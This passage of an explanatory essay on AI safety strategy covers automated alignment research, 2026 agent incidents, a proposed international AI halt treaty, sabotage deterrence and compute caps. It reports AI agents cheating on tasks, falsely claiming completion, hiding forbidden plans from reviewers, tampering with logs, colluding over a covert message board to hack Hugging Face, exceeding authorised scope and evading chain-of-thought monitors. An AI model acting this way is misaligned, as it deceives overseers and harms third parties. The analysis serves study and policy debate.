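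Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail even if none of the AIs involved has hidden aims. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make errors that no human would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished them in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch many such errors today, but this will become more difficult as tasks get harder.

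Correct results can also mislead when researchers combine them. Suppose developers start with even odds that a new system is scheming, and each of ten papers halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they might provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at 33%. AI researchers with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues fear that developers would end up confident in a misaligned system. That is worse than finding no solution, because developers who know they have failed can still decide not to proceed.

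Carlsmith concludes that there is "a real shot" at safely automating alignment research, but he doesn't think this removes the need for restraint. Developers could build an alignment MVP and still fail because they gave it too little time, computing power or staff. Under some plans, developers would therefore pause when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems for alignment research.

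### What automated alignment researchers have done

In April 2026, Anthropic published a direct test, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on a small version of the problem of supervising a more capable system. A weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to do as well as if all the labels had been correct.

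The score is the share of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels that is recovered when the strong model trains on the weak model's labels instead. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, reaching 70% with the weak model's labels scores 0.5. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four established methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

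Further tests were less impressive. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, still double the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, they found no statistically significant improvement. They suspect their implementation was too simple, but they also found that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

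The agents also cheated. On mathematics tasks, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the weak supervisor. On a coding task, another ran the code to check whether it worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Anthropic says the problem was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

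In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a broader set of ten problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth), power seeking and reward hacking. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train a small open model with it for about half an hour, and send the result to a separate evaluator. The rules barred the agents from using test data or copying the behaviour of stronger models.

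The evaluator measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed. It combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. For example, closing 40%, 40% and 5% of the gaps on three benchmarks gives 20%, while an ordinary average would give 28%.

On all ten problems, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they almost always reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial scenarios. The improvements were partial. In a later comparison on sycophancy, the runs with the full set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

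Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems, taking 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison is tilted in the agents' favour, however. The researchers had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. The bar was also low on three of the seven problems, where no human idea scored above zero while leaving the model's general abilities intact. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They envisage people choosing what to measure, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining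 what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

The experiment closest to the step-by-step plan used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment-relevant training, people had chosen which ten failures to measure, and the two models were almost equally capable.

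Monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main experiments, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, and in eight it had tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden. None of the 39 methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and that a researcher more intent on high scores might tamper with the evaluation itself.

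### Harder cases from 2026

Agents at OpenAI did something close to that in July 2026, while OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models with some of their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they communicated through an improvised message board.

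Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident with two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He reports that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it.

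Training had made the problem worse. NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an article circulated by an association of American credit union regulators, explains that training reinforces whatever a model did on the way to a correct answer. So a model that solved a task in May after using an earlier message board became more likely to use a new one later. OpenAI also found that its models became more likely to probe their surroundings for weaknesses as training went on.

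A security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and OpenAI staff traced it to agents using a message board but decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company didn't know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI asked outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, and they spent only six days on its premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

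The incident supports Scher and colleagues' point about persistent misbehaviour and is also relevant to automated alignment research. Anthropic's automated researchers share findings on a forum and try to raise a score assigned by a separate program, much as OpenAI's agents did. If such agents worked together to deceive the scorer, adding more of them would increase both the research and the deception. A summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

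The incident is weaker evidence for the danger Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, the task was hacking, and the attack arose from cheating on a test. The agents' behaviour doesn't establish that they had long-term aims of their own. People also discovered the failure and could study it, which is the kind of learning Christiano expects.

That kind of learning depends on seeing what a system is doing, and this became harder with OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Many developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" from previous models in how well monitors can use this reasoning. According to the trade publication Forkast, Astra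 scored 60.9% on a measure of its ability to control its written reasoning, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with more control over what it writes may be better able to leave out what a monitor is looking for.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade monitoring under adversarial conditions, though the evidence so far comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides secret reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. But its reasoning also became harder to check, which makes it harder to tell whether its improved behaviour on these measures is genuine.

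Later the same month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. This shows that a leading developer had not fixed a basic alignment problem in its newest system, but also that testing can catch such a problem before release, at least when the model does not hide it.

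### From today's models to a jump

Misbehaviour in current systems is fairly direct evidence that present methods fall short, because developers tried to prevent it and failed. Good behaviour in current systems is weaker evidence about how a superintelligent system would behave, since it would have options that no current system has. Anthropic's experiments show that AI agents can quickly find partial fixes for failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the fixes survive extensive further training, and their method does not help with failures that nobody has thought to measure.

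In a fast takeoff, alignment research would also have to keep up with capabilities research. Chen and colleagues expect it to struggle, because their agents could test an idea in half an hour, whereas some serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days. To see why the slow parts matter, suppose that alignment needs ten more years of research at the human pace, and that AI speeds up some of it while the rest takes as long as it does now. If the two parts cannot overlap, the time needed is as follows.

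| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Time needed if AI does it 10 times faster | Time needed if AI does it 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 95% | 17 months | 7 months |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how much research is needed. But in the first two rows, making the AI ten times faster saves less time than raising the share of the work it can do. That share depends largely on whether AI systems can do research that is hard to check. Anthropic hopes that better methods for learning from weak supervisors would let it train AI systems to do such research. Bowkis and colleagues think this is still an open problem, because nobody can directly measure whether the training carries over to tasks that people can't grade.

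They suggest experiments that would get closer to an answer. Researchers could give an AI the notes and code from a real project that finished after its training data ends, then check whether it reaches the original team's conclusion. One group could also hide errors in a set of research papers while another group tries to find them with AI help. The right answers are known in both cases, so researchers could measure how often convincing but mistaken work gets through.

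## An international halt: how it would work and whether states would agree

The most far-reaching form of prevention is an international halt. MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty for one in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, its fifteen articles borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. They would cap the computing power used to train new models, ban some kinds of research and set up an organisation to run the halt, whose rules determine who could enforce the halt and who could end it.

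### Who would run the halt

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would sit at the top and act only by consensus. It would set the budget and overall policy, approve short-notice inspections and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body. The technical body would do the daily work of tracking AI chips, checking what their owners use them for and updating the limits. In an emergency its head could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either government could veto the technical body's decisions.

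Scher and colleagues assume that the American and Chinese governments will not trust each other, so the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Each government would also use its own intelligence services to look for cheating. Medium-sized training runs would need written approval from both countries' inspectors at the site. Member countries would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum.

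Other countries could join, but would get a vote on the Council only if its members let them in. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all to follow the United States and China, partly for the security and the access to AI infrastructure that membership could bring. Members would deny advanced AI hardware to countries that stayed out, and might impose sanctions on them.

Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its international status is delicate. It does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI.

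### Enforcement and exit

A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. The Council could then order a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions" against a project to build superintelligence, even in a country that had never signed. These could include hacking the project, seizing its chips or bombing its data centres. The attacking country would have to say publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. The other members would agree not to retaliate against a proportionate attack, and the Council would review the attack. MIRI argues that the treaty would make war less likely, because governments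 alarmed by a rival's project might attack even without a treaty, and the treaty would give them other options to try first.

The consensus rule weakens this procedure in the two countries where it matters most. Every Council member must approve a challenge inspection, so China and the United States could each block one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies, the inspectors already on site, and threats. Scher and colleagues call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement".

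A country could leave after giving twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After it left, other countries could still attack any superintelligence project on its territory.

The treaty would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt, including a mature alignment field, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project that would develop advanced AI cautiously. Governments might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Because amendments need consensus, either founding member could block the other from ending the halt, and the other could then leave it only by withdrawing from the treaty.

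### Why a pause by one country would be short

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. This is why they want a halt to cover every country.

The six months are how long a Chinese company would need to catch up to where American companies had stopped. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. It might take longer than the present race suggests if Chinese developers depend on American advances, because they would have nothing left to copy once they caught up. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote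 AI governance*.

Barnett and Scher suggest that even with a short lead, the United States could stop first and negotiate while its rivals caught up, and the sacrifice would show that it took the danger seriously. If the lead were too small, both sides would have to stop at the same time. But six months is very little time to negotiate a treaty. The Soviet Union and the United States took nine years of intermittent talks to agree on START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. A pause by one country would therefore help most if negotiators had already settled the main terms.

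### Stopping rivals by threatening sabotage

Governments might also hold each other back without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would have reason to fear for its own survival, whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. It would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a rival that expected sabotage would not try to build the system. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in roughly this position.

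Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of escalation so that neither side mistakes one kind of attack for another. It begins with spying, then covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks on the same sites, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They expect physical attacks to be unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, which makes sabotage harder to detect.

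A government could try to protect its project by burying the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, while hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. They also want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, following the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

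Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They argue that a treaty without verification would be ineffective, and that governments would break it unless they feared the use of force. These objections are weaker against the later MIRI draft, which includes both inspectors and military action.

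The two plans also overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues hope governments will use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections and might build joint off switches. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. Barnett and Scher think a standoff with enough monitoring would come to resemble the off switch they propose.

Under either plan, each government would have to conclude that cheating was not worth it. That depends on how dangerous it thinks cheating is and how likely it is to get caught. Suppose that keeping to a halt is worth 0, secretly building a superintelligence that stays under control is worth 100, and losing control of one is worth −1,000. If the government puts the chance of losing control at 10%, cheating is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10, so it would keep to the halt even if it had no chance of getting caught.

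If the government puts that chance at 2%, cheating is worth 78. If getting caught ends the project and leaves the government 50 worse off, it would cheat unless it thought it had at least about a 61% chance of getting caught. Persuading governments of the danger and improving verification can therefore partly replace each other.

The example assumes the rival is keeping to the halt. A government that believed its rival was cheating might expect to lose if it held back. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

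Barnett and Scher point out that sabotage also requires a government to notice a dangerous project and disable it before the project gives a rival a decisive advantage. If AI systems that could automate AI research already existed, the time available might be very short, even if the rival had little hardware. The threat of sabotage would therefore be least dependable in a fast takeoff, when a delay of a few weeks in noticing the project could be too long.

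Saboteurs could also run out of methods, since the victim learns about its weaknesses from each attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

Iran's nuclear programme offers some support for this worry. The United States and Israel reportedly used Stuxnet, a cyberweapon, to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but both countries still thought it necessary to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A similar attack on China or the United States would target a country with nuclear weapons.

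Barnett and Scher compare the halt and the threat of sabotage with two other futures. In the first, a national project they call reckless, the US government would use superintelligence to control AI development worldwide. In the second, light-touch regulation, private companies keep racing with little government involvement. In the table, "lock-in" means a lasting bad outcome, such as a stable global dictatorship.

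| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Middling |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Middling | Middling |
| Threat of sabotage | Middling | Low | High | Middling |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they favour the halt partly because they are for a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving one among its drawbacks but do not include it in the scores. A government choosing a strategy would also have to consider the risks of trying for a halt and failing.

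### Whether a halt would strengthen authoritarian rule

A halt would give governments powers over AI hardware, training runs and researchers, and they could use those powers against their opponents. Hendrycks and colleagues report that supporters of a hands-off approach already object to chip export controls, arguing that these would concentrate power and enable a one-world government. The MIRI draft goes much further than export controls and gives an authoritarian government a veto over the whole system.

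Authoritarian members might also find it easier to cheat. Verification would rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, and people are probably less willing to speak where the state punishes dissent severely. Promising them asylum would help only those who could leave the country.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. Without a halt, they expect a private company to build the first superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. If the system were aligned, those people could gain unmatched military and economic power. Scher and colleagues add that the US government already uses many of the powers a halt would need, including extensive surveillance, inspections of nuclear facilities and restrictions on publishing nuclear research. They suggest limiting any new powers through narrow legal authority,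 transparency and shared international control.

Barnett and Scher also compare routes to a halt. A country that won the race and then stopped everyone else would hold enormous power over the rest of the world. A treaty that placed the same obligations on every member would carry less of this danger, though the later draft gives the United States and China far more authority than other members.

How convincing this is depends on what would happen without a halt. If superintelligence is close and developers can align it, there is a serious danger that a small group will seize power, and a halt could prevent that. If superintelligence is decades away, governments would acquire the surveillance powers long before any such group existed to restrain.

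The table's ratings also give the reply only limited support, because the risk of lock-in is middling under both a halt and light-touch regulation, and worse only under the national project. Two options with the same rating on a three-level scale can still differ greatly, and light-touch regulation might turn into a national project. Even so, the case for a halt looks stronger on preventing loss of control than on protecting political freedom.

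### One treaty that worked and one that failed

START I, which took nine years to negotiate, shows what made a successful agreement possible. Each side agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 warheads, which meant phasing out more than 4,000. They exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons, shared data from missile tests and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

Verification of START I was feasible because missiles and bombers are large enough to count and difficult to hide from satellites. The largest AI data centres are also visible from space, and they use as much electricity as a small city. But both sides kept thousands of warheads under START I, so hiding a few dozen more would have gained either side very little. An AI treaty would need much more reliable verification, because a single hidden project could defeat it by producing a superintelligence.

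A halt would also require governments to give up more than past bans did. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that past bans often covered technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful to economies and armed forces well before progress would have to stop. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities and of the US technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

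The NPT is widely credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, but it failed in North Korea. Foreign intelligence had pointed to undeclared plutonium production there, and the International Atomic Energy Agency called for a special inspection. North Korea later withdrew from the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but the weapons programme continued. Other governments had detected the cheating but could not stop it by any means they were willing to use.

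To avoid a repeat, the draft AI treaty would require a departing country to give up its chips first. This works only if the country cooperates or others can force it to, and nobody could easily force the United States or China. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, including switches that would let each government permanently disable the other's AI chips, and placing data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if a member withdrew. The two governments would have to accept these measures in advance, each giving its main rival the power to cripple an important industry.

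### What companies and governments have done

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once, so they sketch a path they call hypothetical. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips and research. The two countries would then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about powerful systems, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after taking these steps.

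Public pressure for a ban grew in October 2025, when researchers, public figures and others began signing a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Tens of thousands signed, so the idea has support well beyond MIRI, but the signatures do not establish what share of the public agrees or what people would give up for a ban. Scher and colleagues do not include public support in their suggested conditions for ending the halt, as the statement does.

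Companies have shown they can stop some of their work, but they have not committed to a general halt. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The same fear of losing ground makes a pause by one country unattractive.

Later pauses followed failures inside the companies. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and using its most capable models, which the Associated Press linked to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in additional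 safeguards. These decisions show that stopping is technically possible and that companies will accept some losses to do it. But each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and no outside body could hold it to the decision.

Some company leaders now want slower AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. His proposal is closer to a managed slowdown than to a halt. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace development, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

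President Trump has resisted binding limits. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

Relations between the United States and China have changed more, though from a low starting point. When officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser at the time of the meeting, told the newspaper that China naturally sees American proposals for restrictions as a trap. The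 two countries nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI. According to TAG24, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Both governments can pursue that aim without slowing their own AI development.

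In September the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents.

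The United States and China had promised a further exchange by November. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue the following week in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. But when they agreed on the warning channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

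On Scher and colleagues' path, the nuclear agreement is a foundation for the first stage, and the warning channel belongs to the second. The path pairs these steps with a promise on cyberattacks, an exchange of confidential information about powerful systems and notice of large training runs, but the two governments have announced none of these. Their existing agreements do not limit what either government may build.

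In response to doubts about political will, MIRI says that governments often lack the will for a policy until they suddenly find it, and suggests that a crisis or near miss might cause such a change. The events of 2026 partly tested this idea. Mythos revived talks between the two governments, and the Hugging Face attack gave both an example of what a warning channel might be for, but neither has yet accepted a limit on its own AI development.

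Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. According to VOA, he argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That makes an agreement to stop difficult for both, because the United States would give up its lead and China would give up its chance to overtake.

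## Caps on computing power

A halt needs a rule that inspectors can check, and most proposals rely on a compute cap, a legal limit on the number of operations a developer may use to train an AI system. Training also takes data, algorithms and skilled staff, but data and algorithms are easy to copy and staff can change employers, while chips are physical and expensive. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that large clusters of chips are easier to detect than data or algorithms, that authorities can deny people access to chips, and that engineers can measure how much computing a set of chips can do.

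Very few companies make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors in them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors, and two or three firms dominate the market for the chips' memory. Scher and colleagues describe this supply chain and think inspectors could monitor it fairly easily, though they note that China is building its own.

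Supporters of compute caps would rather limit AI systems' abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before training it. Tests on a finished system may come too late, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that such tests cannot reveal dangers nobody has thought to look for. Supporters propose limiting compute instead because larger training runs have generally produced more capable systems. This substitute is imperfect, since a developer could obey the limit and still build something dangerous.

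### The proposed limits

The proposal to cap training runs at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) goes back to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed that governments ban the development, possession and use of systems trained with more than that amount. Developers training systems with 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they followed safety rules. Governments would review the limits at least once a year, because Miotti expected better algorithms to make smaller runs dangerous.

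In *Close the Gates* (2024), a later version of an essay first posted in 2023, the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls for a hard cap on the computation used to train an AI system and another on how fast a trained system may run. He cites an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. He calculates that such a system needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second to process text at human speed.

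The MIRI draft treaty of 2025 keeps Miotti's upper limit, banning training above 10^24 FLOP, and adds others. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would first have to show inspectors their code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 would need no approval. Further training of existing models would have its own cap of 10^23. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

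Scher and colleagues proposed the upper limit after developers had passed it. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, including China's DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels. The European Union's AI Act also uses a FLOP threshold, but models that cross it face extra scrutiny rather than a ban.

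### How long a secret run would take

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40% of that. Sixteen H100s would then perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10^15, operations a second. At that rate they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. The table gives the same calculation for larger clusters.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
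|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume the chips use less precise arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, and run at 50% of their maximum speed. Under these assumptions, sixteen chips take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The draft would count each of these less precise operations in full, so a developer could not make a run look smaller by switching to them.

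Under both sets of assumptions, an illegal training run from scratch would be slow on 16 chips. The cap on further training is easier to break. Someone with 16 undeclared chips and a copy of an openly available model could reach 10^23 FLOP in six months, or in about ten weeks under the faster assumptions.

Clusters of around a thousand chips may be the most troublesome, since a single cluster could exceed the main cap within a month. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100.

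### How better algorithms weaken a cap

A fixed cap becomes less strict as developers learn to do more with the same compute. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, one that takes 10^24 FLOP now will take 10^22 in about 4.2 years. At sixfold a year, the same reduction takes about 2.6 years. After this hundredfold reduction, sixteen chips could finish in 18 days a job that would take them five years today.

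A cheat with 16 chips would therefore finish sooner by waiting to start. At the threefold rate, waiting a year and a half shortens the run from five years to about eleven months, so the whole project takes under two and a half years.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Scher and colleagues take the lower figure from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. Cunningham and colleagues also start from threefold but cite an estimate of tenfold, at which a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^22 in two years. Much of the disagreement comes from two problems that also affect estimates of r, the returns to research effort. Counting improvements made after the main training run raises the estimate, while crediting some of the gains to extra hardware lowers it. If some methods save compute only in very large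 runs, a small secret cluster would benefit less than the average suggests.

Progress can also be more sudden than the average suggests. Ho estimates that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A gain like that could make a cap too loose before anyone had time to revise it.

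The limit Miotti proposed in 2023 has already loosened in this way. With efficiency tripling each year, 10^24 FLOP in 2026 achieves what would have taken about 2.7 × 10^25 in 2023. That is slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4, so developers could now match GPT-4 under a cap that would have kept them well short of it in 2023.

Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest running a broad set of capability tests and lowering the cap whenever a model reaches an earlier score with less compute. At the threefold rate, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to about 3 × 10^23 after one year and 10^23 after two. The limit on unmonitored hardware would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, or in about a year and a half at the sixfold rate. After that, inspectors would have to monitor powerful personal computers, which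 Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

### Finding existing chips

Inspectors would first have to find the chips already in use. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day of the agreement, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, with two years allowed for the rest. This schedule does not match their draft, which gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above 16 and move it to a declared site.

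The largest data centres can be identified by their size, heat and power lines. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a survey from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements. Smaller sites are harder to spot. A thousand H100 chips, at about 700 watts each, draw about 700 kilowatts, which would not look unusual in an industrial building. Inspectors would have to find these clusters through sales records, site visits and interviews with the people who build and maintain data centres. For the smallest clusters, Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips from owners who come forward and running sting operations against illegal dealers.

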